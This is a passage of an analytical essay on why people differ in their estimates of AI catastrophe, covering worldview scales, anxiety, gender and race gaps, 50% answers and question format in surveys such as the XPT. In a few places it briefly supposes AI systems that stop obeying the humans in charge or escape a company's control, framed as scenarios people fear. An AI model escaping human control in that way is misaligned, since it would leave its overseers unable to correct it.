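This comparison favours general sensitivity, which would include any habit of choosing high numbers. The crossed pattern concerns the variance left over once a person's average rating is known, so a fairer test is how much of that variance worldview explains, which can be calculated from Sjöberg's figures. Adding Dake's scales explained a further 3.8 percentage points of the variance for society's problems, or about 6% of what remained, and 0.8 points for risks, or about 1.5%.

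A stated catastrophe probability is more like a rating of a risk's size than a judgement of a social problem's seriousness. The Fresno results therefore suggest that worldview affects which dangers people want to talk about, and want governments to act on, more than it affects the probabilities they state.

### Were the scales and hazards badly chosen?

Defenders of cultural theory reply that Dake's scales are too crude to test it. Kahan points out that, because each worldview has its own scale, the same person can score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. The theory makes no clear prediction about such people. He replaced the four scales with two, each running between opposites:

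- **Hierarchy to egalitarianism**, with items such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."
- **Individualism to communitarianism**, with items such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

Everyone then has a single position on each. The short versions have six items each and reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.76, compared with 0.60 to 0.73 for Dake's scales in Fresno. Kahan's example of someone high on both hierarchy and individualism is the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements, who scoffs at global warming but fears that sexual deviance will ruin his community. Such a man is "selectively, not uniformly, risk sensitive".

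Sjöberg calculates that correcting for unreliable measurement raises the typical explained variance only from 5% to 7%, so better reliability alone wouldn't make the theory a strong explanation. Kahan also says it is unfair to expect American items to work when translated into Swedish, since people elsewhere may attach different meanings to them. That objection is reasonable for the European studies, but it doesn't apply to the Fresno study, where Americans answered American items.

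The argument about hazards is more promising, because cultural theory makes predictions about dangers that have become part of a political fight. An average over 51 hazards will include many that nobody fights about, for which worldview should explain nothing. Sjöberg answers that citing only the highest correlations gives a misleading picture of the theory's power, and that Dake's scales did no better than average on technology, which is supposed to be the theory's speciality. He seems right about the typical hazard. For a particular hazard such as AI, worldview's explanatory power depends on whether the hazard has become a marker of political identity, as climate change has in the United States.

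### Protecting an identity

Douglas and Wildavsky said that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs support their way of life. This claim doesn't explain how a way of life shapes what an individual believes. In *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) propose a psychological mechanism called *identity-protective cognition*, the tendency to accept or dismiss claims of danger in whichever way supports one's cultural identity.

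A keen hunter might read a study reporting that keeping a gun at home makes a fatal accident more likely. If he accepts this, he may have to argue with his friends and think less of something he is proud of, but little happens if he rejects it, because his opinion won't change the law and he already believes he is careful. So he searches the study for flaws and finds some. He would have read a study with the opposite result much less critically.

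In a survey of 1,800 people, Kahan and colleagues found that how gender and race related to perceived risk depended on worldview. This is what they had expected if people were protecting their identities, a mechanism that doesn't involve feeling afraid.

The worldview explanation also makes a different prediction about people who reason well. If anxiety distorts estimates because people consult their feelings instead of thinking, more careful thinking should reduce the distortion. But if people are defending an identity, skill at reasoning may make them better at defending it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, report that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over the risks of climate change. This could be relevant to the XPT, whose well-informed participants argued for four months and hardly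 changed their estimates. But nobody measured their worldviews, and people also fail to persuade each other for more ordinary reasons.

### What each worldview should think about AI

Cultural theory is hard to apply to AI because people can see AI as several kinds of thing, and the theory's prediction differs for each.

Some people may see AI as a form of corporate power, because a few rich companies are building it, largely in secret, and the harm could be global and irreversible. On that view, egalitarians should fear AI more than anyone else does.

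Someone else may see machines as a *threat to order* because they could impersonate people, help criminals and stop obeying the humans in charge. Hierarchists should be the most alarmed by this threat. But hierarchists also trust experts and officials, so they may wait to be told whether to worry, and experts disagree about that.

AI can also look like *enterprise*, a new industry that governments want to regulate before it has done much harm. Individualists who see it this way are likely to play down the danger, though they might worry if the AI belonged to the state.

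With predictions this flexible, almost any survey result could count as support. The Norwich study shows this problem. Marris and colleagues expected genetic engineering to worry egalitarians but not hierarchists, yet both egalitarianism and hierarchy correlated with concern on at least one of the five questions, possibly because some respondents were thinking of human reproduction rather than crops. On car driving, egalitarians seemed to be thinking of exhaust fumes and road building, while individualists were thinking of crashes, so people who appear to disagree about the size of one risk may be rating different risks.

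Asking specifically about human extinction should reduce this ambiguity but won't remove it, because people can still imagine different causes. It may also weaken the effect of worldview, because extinction would end every way of life and benefit none. Worldviews might then affect mainly whom people blame and what they want done.

### Political ideology and AI concern

Recent evidence on politics comes from the American survey in which people who worried about AI also worried about bad driving. Rafe and colleagues estimated the odds of belonging to their most concerned group, Extreme Alarm, rather than the next most concerned, the Concerned Pragmatists. Republicans had odds 1.20 times those of Democrats (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.45). Each step towards the conservative end of a five-step ideology scale multiplied the odds by 0.90 (0.82 to 0.98).

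These effects nearly cancel. A conservative Republican is two steps to the right of a liberal Democrat, so the ratio of their odds is 1.20 × 0.90², or 0.97.

However, the study is inconsistent about the direction of its ideology scale, which runs from very conservative to very liberal in the list of variables but the other way in the results. If the list is right, the conservative Republican has about 1.5 times the liberal Democrat's odds of being in Extreme Alarm. That would fit earlier surveys that Rafe and colleagues cite, including one from 2025, in which conservatives tended to be more concerned about AI.

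Neither version suggests that politics matters much. Together, the ten social and political characteristics improved the model's fit only slightly (pseudo-R² = 0.025). Republicans and Democrats also divided into much the same four groups when Rafe and colleagues analysed them separately. But the survey predates the wide publicity for p(doom) in 2026, and partisans may have learned since then which view their side expects them to hold.

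The weak result for party affiliation doesn't rule out a stronger effect of worldview. American conservatives include both hierarchists, who may see AI as a threat to order, and individualists, who may see it as a form of enterprise. If the hierarchists are more worried than average and the individualists less, conservatives as a group will be about as worried as everyone else.

### Citing cultural theory without measuring worldview

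Rafe and colleagues attribute the link between AI concern and driving concern to "underlying worldviews" and present their results as support for cultural theory, but they did not measure worldview. Their survey included questions on party and ideology but no items from Dake or Kahan.

The people most alarmed by AI were also the most worried about both cyclists and drivers who smoke marijuana. We would expect concerns to rise together like this if temperament were responsible. Kahan quotes Douglas and Wildavsky as saying that a worldview "shuts out perception of some dangers and highlights others". If worldview were responsible, the people most alarmed by AI should have been calmer than others about something, perhaps worrying more about cyclists but less about drivers who smoke marijuana.

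The driving results therefore count slightly against worldview as the main explanation. A stronger test would have included hazards that hierarchists and egalitarians are known to disagree about. Bouyer and colleagues did measure worldview directly, in a French survey that did not include AI among its hazards. They found modest effects of worldview and almost none of trait anxiety.

### Measuring both in one sample

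To compare the two explanations, researchers have to measure temperament and worldview in the same people. Sjöberg's 2003 study tested personality in one sample and worldview in another, so it can't show whether either matters once the other is known. His Fresno survey included a rough measure of temperament, though not of anxiety, based on how satisfied people were with 25 everyday things. Their satisfaction was mostly unrelated to which of society's problems they thought serious, so worldview was the better predictor of those judgments.

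Peters and Slovic (1996), in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, found that worldview and the feelings attached to people's mental images of nuclear power each helped predict support for it. But these feelings were about one technology and were themselves related to worldview. A measure of trait anxiety would have been more useful here because it doesn't mention the hazard.

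An experiment could address the problem that AI means different things to different people. Participants would complete Kahan's short scales and a trait-anxiety questionnaire, then estimate the probability of one of three AI catastrophes, chosen at random. In these, a secretive company loses control of its system, criminals use AI to bring down governments and courts, or a state hands its economy to an AI planner that goes wrong. If worldview explains the estimates, egalitarians, hierarchists and individualists should each give their highest estimates for a different scenario. If temperament explains them, anxious people should give higher estimates than calm people for all three.

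Some cultural theorists would object that worldviews belong to institutions rather than individuals. As Kahan describes this position, people adopt the outlook of the institution they are in and change it when they move. He doubts this, but suggests testing it by moving people between institutions at random. A more practical test would follow researchers who leave a university for an AI company. If their catastrophe estimates changed while their anxiety scores stayed the same, the workplace would be a better explanation than temperament, although new information from inside the company could also shift their estimates.

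Temperament may also partly shape worldview, in which case the two aren't really rival explanations. Fatalism is the most obvious candidate. Dake's fatalism items include "I have often been treated unfairly" and "The future is too uncertain for a person to make serious plans", which could easily appear in a test of pessimism. Kahan suspects that fatalism is a personality trait and leaves it out of his scales. Temperament could influence other worldviews too. An anxious person might want strong authorities and clear rules, or a society that looks after everyone.

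The meaning of a simple correlation between anxiety and fear of AI depends on which of these is true. Suppose that anxiety directly raises concern by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation of anxiety, and that anxiety has a correlation of 0.3 with hierarchy. If hierarchy lowers concern about AI by 0.19, roughly matching its association with concern about technology in Fresno, the indirect effect is 0.3 × −0.19, or about −0.06. The overall correlation would be only 0.04, and a researcher who ignored worldview would conclude that anxiety hardly matters. If anxiety instead has the same correlation with egalitarianism, and egalitarianism raises concern by the Fresno figure of 0.36, the indirect effect is about +0.11. The overall correlation would then be 0.21, and about half of it would come from anxious people's egalitarianism.

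## Gender, race and perceived risk from AI

Women tend to rate hazards as more dangerous than men do, and they also tend to score higher on anxiety and neuroticism. But in the United States the gap in risk ratings between men and women depended on race, which a difference in anxiety doesn't easily explain.

### The white male effect

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz analysed telephone interviews held with 1,512 Americans in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste, stress and sunbathing, on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high).

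White women gave higher ratings than white men for all 25 hazards. Among the 214 nonwhite respondents, men and women differed significantly only on stress. White men's ratings averaged about 2.8, while the other three groups averaged 3.1 or more. Researchers later called this pattern the *white male effect*.

Flynn and colleagues then asked which white men were responsible for the difference. They removed white men in order of average rating, lowest first, until the average of those remaining matched the average of everyone else. They had to remove 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, though later papers usually say 30%.

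The procedure would have found a group like these men even if there were nothing unusual about them, though later writers have often treated them as an unusual minority who produce the whole gap. Being a white man correlated at 0.33 with low ratings, which implies that white men averaged about 0.7 standard deviations below everyone else. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of the same width, removing the lowest 44% of white men would close a gap of that size. The real figure was 40%, so moderately lower ratings among white men in general fit the data about as well as a fearless minority does. Another 124 people, mostly white women, had scores within the range of the 246.

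The 246 men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the rest of the sample. They were also more likely to trust the people who build, run and regulate nuclear power plants (63%, compared with 40% of everyone else). But the men all rated hazards low, while most of the others rated them higher. Women who rate hazards low may be just as trusting, so it would have been more informative to compare the men with the 124 other people who gave low ratings.

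In 2000, Finucane and colleagues revisited the question with a new national survey in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*. They found that white men again differed from other groups, but that the pattern was more complex than it had first seemed. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2005) reports that Asian men rated some hazards much as white men did. It also mentions a study in which Taiwanese American men resembled white men, so whatever lowers the ratings isn't unique to white men.

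### Why white men might see less danger

If anxiety explained the gap, women should give higher ratings than men in every racial group. White women did give higher ratings than white men, but nonwhite women did not give higher ratings than nonwhite men. The survey included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. It probably would have detected a gap as large as the one among white people, but it could easily have missed a small effect of anxiety.

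Flynn and colleagues preferred an explanation based on power: white men may see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it". If so, people with less power should give higher ratings whatever their sex or race. But adjusting for income, education, politics, perceived control over health risks and several other factors reduced the coefficient for being a white man only from 0.33 to 0.31. Income and a question about control are crude measures of power, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) measured people's sense of vulnerability and environmental injustice more directly. These measures helped to explain the ratings, but adjusting for them didn't remove the differences by gender and race.

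Some groups may also face more harm. About 65% of nonwhite respondents in the 1994 study said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with 45% of white respondents. Nonwhite respondents' higher risk ratings may therefore reflect what they have seen. This can't explain why white men rated sunbathing as less dangerous than nonwhite women did, since fair skin burns more easily.

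If trust explains the gap, the gap should narrow among people who trust authorities equally. The answers of the white men who gave low risk ratings make this plausible, but Flynn and colleagues did not include trust when they adjusted for other factors.

Braman and colleagues tested the idea that people dismiss claims of danger when accepting them would threaten their identity. In their paper, an early draft of the 2007 study by Kahan and colleagues, they call this motive "cultural status anxiety". The phrase refers to conflict between social groups over prestige, not to trait anxiety. The researchers expected hierarchical white men to be the most dismissive of environmental risks, because these men's standing depends on industry and government. They expected egalitarian men and women to agree with each other.

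In one survey, 1,844 Americans answered questions about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. The table gives average concern among white respondents. "Solidarists" are people who put the community before the individual.

| Worldview | White men | White women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.61 | 2.90 | 0.29 |
| Hierarchical solidarists | 2.80 | 3.07 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 3.10 | 3.28 | 0.18 |
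| Egalitarian solidarists | 3.23 | 3.35 | 0.12 |

The gap was largest among hierarchists, as predicted, but it remained among egalitarian individualists. Worldview also accounted for the race difference, since the small coefficient for being Black was no longer significant after adjusting for it.

Worldview explained much less of the difference between men and women. Adjusting for it reduced the coefficient for being female only from 0.14 to 0.11. The coefficient fell to 0.03 in a different analysis, which replaced the worldview scales with a single variable for hierarchical white men. Kahan takes results like these to show that there is no white male effect, only a "white male hierarch individualist effect", in the words of a Cultural Cognition Project post. But the variable for hierarchical white men is partly defined by sex, so it shows that most of the gap comes from this group without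 explaining why hierarchical men worry less than hierarchical women. Anxiety could still be part of the reason, because the survey measured thrill-seeking but not anxiety.

### Women's and men's views of AI

In November 2023, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked about 3,000 Americans and Canadians whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women were slightly more sceptical than men, averaging 4.87 on a scale from 0 to 10 compared with 4.38, according to NDTV. Both averages were below the midpoint.

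In the study, published in January 2026, Magistro and colleagues attribute the gap partly to risk aversion and partly to exposure to harms such as job loss. They measured risk aversion by offering a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. They also found that men and women supported AI about equally when it was certain to create jobs, but that women became more sceptical when the effect on jobs was uncertain (Northeastern Global News, *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, 2026). Exposure through work can't be the whole explanation, because women saw more risk both in jobs that AI complements and in those it may automate, according to Fortune (2026).

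Risk aversion is different from thinking a bad outcome is likely. Someone who takes a certain $1,000 over a coin flip may fully agree that the coin is fair. Similarly, a man and a woman could both give AI a 10% chance of causing mass unemployment but disagree about whether its risks outweigh its benefits, because she considers that gamble unacceptable and he doesn't.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) used a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. This gap of about 5 percentage points was 9 points among people concerned about AI's environmental effects and 17 among those concerned about its effects on mental health. In a statistical model of who uses AI, concern about risks was the second most important predictor for women aged 18 to 35 and the fifth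 for men of that age.

The British results are mainly about how people act on their concerns. A woman may be more likely than an equally worried man to stop using chatbots because of concerns about mental health. Stephany and Duszynski argue that this can be a reasonable response to real harms, and that men's behaviour shouldn't be the standard for judging women's. Their index of concern covers mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs, so it doesn't measure p(doom).

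Other studies suggest that the gender gap depends on the question. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people, found that women were more afraid than men of a "cybernetic revolt", but men were more anxious about being replaced at work. Both differences were small, at about 0.12 standard deviations. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) found no significant gender difference in awareness of AI risks among 139 students, though a sample that small could have missed a moderate difference. Computer science students were more aware of the risks than students outside computing and data science, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for concern.

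The political pattern behind the white male effect doesn't hold consistently for AI either. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, men saw less risk than women in driverless cars and AI medical diagnosis, but conservatives saw more risk than liberals. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, surveyed 472 people in Serbia about ChatGPT. Men who favoured strong authority and inequality between groups were more negative about it, while women with the same outlook were more positive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hierarchical men generally played down technological dangers. Serbian hierarchists may see ChatGPT as a threat to order, whereas American ones saw environmentalism that way.

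### Catastrophe and extinction

A gender gap in concern about AI does not necessarily produce a gap in extinction estimates, and polling on extinction gives little sign that women are more worried about AI than men. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the public would mention AI. Men tended to mention it more often than women, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gender differences were clearer for nuclear weapons, which men were more likely to name, and climate change, which women were more likely to name.

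This poll is an imperfect test, because someone who names climate change has one fewer choice left for AI. It also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. A woman who leaves AI off her list might still put the probability of extinction from AI at 5%, while a man who lists it might put it at 1%.

Among researchers, by contrast, women and underrepresented minorities were more likely than average to think AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed 327 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Overall, 36% agreed, compared with 46% of women and 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in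 the field. Women made up a quarter of the sample, which implies that about 33% of the other respondents agreed.

This looks like the white male effect, in a group that knows the technology well. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities may doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed them more. That could be right, but the survey didn't test it. The sample included only about 80 women, and people can agree that a catastrophe is "plausible" without giving it a high probability. Two people who both put the chance at 2% might disagree about whether to call it plausible.

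### Does anxiety account for the gap?

Anxiety can explain a gender gap in perceived risk only if women are more anxious than men and anxious people give higher risk ratings than calm people of the same sex. A direct test, which psychologists call a test of mediation, would measure the gap, then check how far it shrinks when anxiety is held constant.

None of the studies described here tests whether anxiety explains the difference between the sexes in perceived risk from AI. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women reported more anxiety about AI and less positive attitudes towards it, but it tested whether the link between anxiety and attitudes differs by sex, which is a separate question. Anxiety about AI would also be a poor measure for this purpose, because it is partly the thing to be explained.

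In *Psychometric Properties of the Chinese Version of the Neuroticism Subscale*, female students scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than male students on anxiety and 0.46 higher on neuroticism as a whole. *Numeracy Gender Gap in STEM Higher Education* notes that researchers have found higher neuroticism among women across countries. If trait anxiety correlates at 0.1 with ratings of public hazards, as seemed reasonable earlier, the difference in anxiety would produce a gender gap in those ratings of roughly 0.37 × 0.1, or 0.04 standard deviations.

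The overall gap between men and women in the 1994 survey was about 0.6 standard deviations, so anxiety would account for around 6% of it. Using the correlation of 0.24 that So and colleagues found for negative events in people's own lives would raise this to about 15%. Both figures may be too high if men are reluctant to admit to either anxiety or concern about risks, because that reluctance would make the two seem more closely related than they are.

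Anxiety could explain a larger share of the gender gap for AI because that gap is sometimes small. Neuroticism correlates at about 0.1 with less favourable attitudes to AI, which implies a gender gap of about 0.05 standard deviations from neuroticism alone. That would be more than a third of the gender gap in fear of a cybernetic revolt.

Holding general risk sensitivity constant should make much more difference. Women rated all 25 hazards higher in 1994, so most of the gap between women and men seems to lie in how risky they find hazards in general. If a rating of AI loads on the common factor at 0.55, as in the earlier example, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations in general risk sensitivity would produce a gap of about 0.33 for AI. Among the language researchers, the difference between 46% and 33% equals about 0.35 standard deviations if their underlying views follow a bell curve. A general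 tendency to see more danger could therefore explain nearly all of that difference.

The gender gap of 0.12 in fear of a cybernetic revolt is smaller than women's general tendency to rate hazards higher would predict. Women in that study may have been *less* afraid of AI than men who were equally worried about other hazards. This calculation combines different countries, decades and questions, so it is only a reason to run the test. The test would show whether the gender gap is specific to AI, but not why women rate hazards higher in general.

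### What a mostly male field does to expert figures

Women make up fewer than one in four AI professionals worldwide, according to Euronews (2026). If women in the field give higher catastrophe estimates than men, surveys of AI researchers will produce lower estimates than they would if the field had equal numbers of women and men.

Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which female physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did, and the survey of language researchers suggests a similar gap for AI. This couldn't be assumed from the gap among the public, because people who choose a technical career may differ from others of their sex.

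With equal numbers of women and men, agreement that AI could plausibly cause a nuclear-level catastrophe would have risen modestly, from 36% to about 39%. Nobody has established whether the same gap of 0.35 standard deviations applies to extinction estimates. If it does, raising the share of women from a quarter to a half in the hypothetical group used earlier would move the average answer from 5% to about 6%. If the group were all women, the average would be about 8%.

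## Numeracy, fifty-fifty answers and the form of the question

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely, but possible" could express that as 1%, 0.01% or 1 in 10 million. The number they choose depends partly on their *numeracy*, meaning skill in understanding and using numbers, including probabilities, and partly on the form of the question. When the organisers of the XPT changed how they asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000.

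### Why rare events get high numbers

Most percentages people see in daily life, such as discounts, exam marks and chances of rain, are whole numbers from 1 to 99. This may be why 1% can feel like the smallest natural answer. If the real chance is one in a million, 1% is 10,000 times too high. In a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed in the percentage chance that humans would go extinct within 100 years. About 20% answered 0 and 12% answered 1, but only 4% gave anything in between.

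Mistakes in stating probabilities near zero also tend to raise a group's average more than they lower it. Suppose ten people all believe that the chance of some event is 0.1%, and one of them misplaces the decimal point by two places. If that person writes 10%, the average rises to 1.09%, about eleven times what the group believes. If they write 0.001% instead, the average only falls to 0.09%.

Asking people about an unlikely event may raise the probability they assign to it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says people mostly ignore such events or treat their probability as zero, but give them too much weight when asked. People's actions can also differ from their stated beliefs. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people believe the risk has gone down but behave more cautiously, according to *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting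 of rare events*.

The way a stated probability is presented affects how likely the event seems. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an event less likely when its probability is given as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim of a coincidental DNA match when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. A survey that describes several ways AI could kill everyone might raise respondents' p(doom) in the same way, even if it tells them nothing new.

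### When 50% means "I don't know"

Surveys about unlikely events often get surprisingly many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed this "blip" in surveys on subjects such as dying from breast cancer and smoking, where 50% seemed far too high. They suspected that many of these people answered 50% to say they had no idea, as "fifty-fifty" can mean in conversation, rather than to estimate a probability. De Bruin (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, describes people writing "50" to express that phrase without intending the number.

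In two studies, Fischhoff and De Bruin found a surplus of 50% answers when people had to supply a number themselves, but not when they chose from a scale with explicit response options. People who believed the chance was even could still have chosen 50% on the scale, so the result suggests that most of the surplus answers did not express that belief.

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to indicate whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. Respondents were more likely to say "don't know" after answering 50% than after giving other numbers. People with less education and lower numeracy gave 50% as their answer more often, and the statistical analysis indicated that this was because they more often did not know the chances.

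Bruine de Bruin and Carman also checked whether the "don't know" answers contained useful information. A person's chance of dying depends heavily on age and illness, so accurate estimates should be related to both. The answers that people explained as "don't know" were less closely related to age, diseases and visits to specialists than the answers they called good estimates were.

Offering explicit numerical options gets rid of the blip at 50%, but a person who has no idea must then choose some other number, which will look like a real estimate. With a "don't know" question, the 50% stays in the data but the researcher knows not to take it too seriously. Some surveys try to prevent the problem with instructions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is equally likely and unlikely. This may help, although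 people with no idea what will happen could easily feel that "equally likely and unlikely" describes their view.

Ignorance is a poor reason to answer 50%. Someone who knows nothing about AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change might give each a 50% chance of causing human extinction. If the four risks are independent, those answers imply a 94% chance that at least one of them wipes out humanity.

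For completed surveys, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, propose redistributing the excess answers at 50%. This can improve estimates for a group, but it can't identify which individuals meant 50%. *What can we learn from the fifties?* likewise treats only some of these answers as uninformative, and a few people do think the chance is one in two.

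### What a few fifties do to an average

Suppose 100 people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Eighty say 1% and twenty say 50%. The mean is (80 × 1% + 20 × 50%)/100, or 10.8%, although nobody gave an answer close to that. The median is 1%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 2.5%.

If 18 of the 20 people who said 50% meant "I don't know", leaving out those 18 reduces the mean from 10.8% to 2.2%, while the median stays at 1%.

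Real surveys have the same kind of gap between median and mean. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If all the others had averaged 5%, about a quarter of the researchers would have had to answer 50% to produce that mean. Some of the gap probably comes from researchers who really expect a disaster, since Kauk notes that answers ran as high as 100%. The gap therefore doesn't show that many of the researchers were confused.

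A median is reliable only while uninformative answers are a minority. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose from ranges of percentages instead of typing a number, and the median before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. Someone with no idea could easily choose a middle range, but people who attend an event about extinction may well think it about as likely as not, and the survey can't separate the two groups.

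In research on temperament, a few extreme answers can make two similar groups look different. If 25 out of 100 anxious people and 15 out of 100 calm people say 50%, and everyone else says 1%, the means are 13.3% and 8.4%. That looks like a substantial effect of anxiety, yet both medians are 1%. The difference in means comes from the ten extra anxious people who said 50%, and they may be frightened of AI or may just have no idea what to write.

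This problem has also arisen with the "Unlikelihood Effect", in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each way it could happen. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect.

### One group of graduates, two sets of answers

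Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who worked with the institute. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

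In a follow-up survey, the institute questioned people from the same sample in another way. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

- a coin landing on tails (1 in 2)
- dying from a lightning strike at some point in life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million).

It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

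| Outcome by 2100 | Graduates, in percentages | Graduates, as "1 in X" after seeing examples | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

The median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from −3.9 to −17.2 in log-odds, a drop of 13.3 units. The middle 90% of nonzero AI estimates in the XPT spanned about the same distance. Changing the form of the question therefore moved the typical graduate's answer about as far as the gap between the most and least worried forecasters in the tournament, excluding the extremes.

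The relative size of the two risks hardly changed, however. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes, and in the "1 in X" format it was 50%. The ratio was 38% for superforecasters and 50% for experts. These ratios are rough, because the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes, but they suggest that people have some idea of how AI compares with other threats and very little idea of the absolute probability of any of them.

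The graduates' original 2% for extinction is close to the experts' 3%, but the similarity may mean only that both groups were using the same percentage scale. Karger admits in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking experts. However, according to *Assessing near term accuracy*, both experts and superforecasters did much better than the educated public on the tournament's 38 near-term questions.

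*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* also reports a median estimate of 5% among Americans for the chance of extinction this century. The same respondents said the chance would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. They may think other problems are more urgent even at a 5% chance of extinction, or they may be using "5%" just to mean "small".

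Senior officials can use numbers like this too. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When pressed for a figure, she said "maybe like 15%".

### Did the examples pull the answers down?

One objection to the second set of answers is that the institute suggested them. People shown a list of very rare events will probably answer with a very small number, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

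The institute's follow-up gives this objection some support. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people gave the lowest probability still on it. Karger says they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only want to say that the risk is very low. In either case, their answers depended on which events the institute listed.

The figure of 1 in 15 million is also hard to believe. It makes human extinction by 2100 less likely than a random newborn becoming president. Both groups in the XPT put the probability of extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times higher than the graduates' answer for all causes. The new format may have replaced an overestimate with an underestimate.

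Percentage questions also anchor answers, even when no example values are printed, because someone facing a box marked "%" is likely to think of numbers between 1 and 99. Anchoring is therefore as good a reason to distrust an answer of 2% as an answer of 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up also changed the list of examples and the form of the answer at the same time. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) separates the two for more ordinary hazards. It describes three studies in which people estimated the chances of unlikely events on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some of them first saw the probabilities of other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and seeing the comparisons did not weaken this effect. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events but changed estimates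 of more common events relatively little.

Both changes therefore probably contributed to the graduates' lower answers. The examples may also have made those answers somewhat more realistic. But the studies found no evidence that comparisons made people's estimates agree better with their ratings on other scales, so examples don't seem to reveal a "true" belief that their percentage answers had failed to show.

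Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the correct answer of around one in 50,000. This is a single case, and Karger warns that examples might not help on average.

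A better experiment would divide people into four groups, two answering in percentages and two as "1 in X". One group in each pair would first see the list of rare events, written in the same format as its answers. If tiny probabilities were mainly due to the list, both groups that saw it would give them, whereas if they were mainly due to the format, both "1 in X" groups would give them.

### Would experts change their answers too?

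When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expects a smaller effect on these groups because experts mostly had views on these risks already and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

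The XPT answers support this to some extent. For natural causes of extinction, at least half the participants answered far below 1%, so they were willing to use tiny numbers when they thought the evidence justified them. Their higher numbers for AI can't come entirely from a reluctance to give very small answers.

The form of a question affects even technical experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI experts for either the probability that an event would happen by a given year or the year by which it would have a given probability of happening. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the choice between them affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey.

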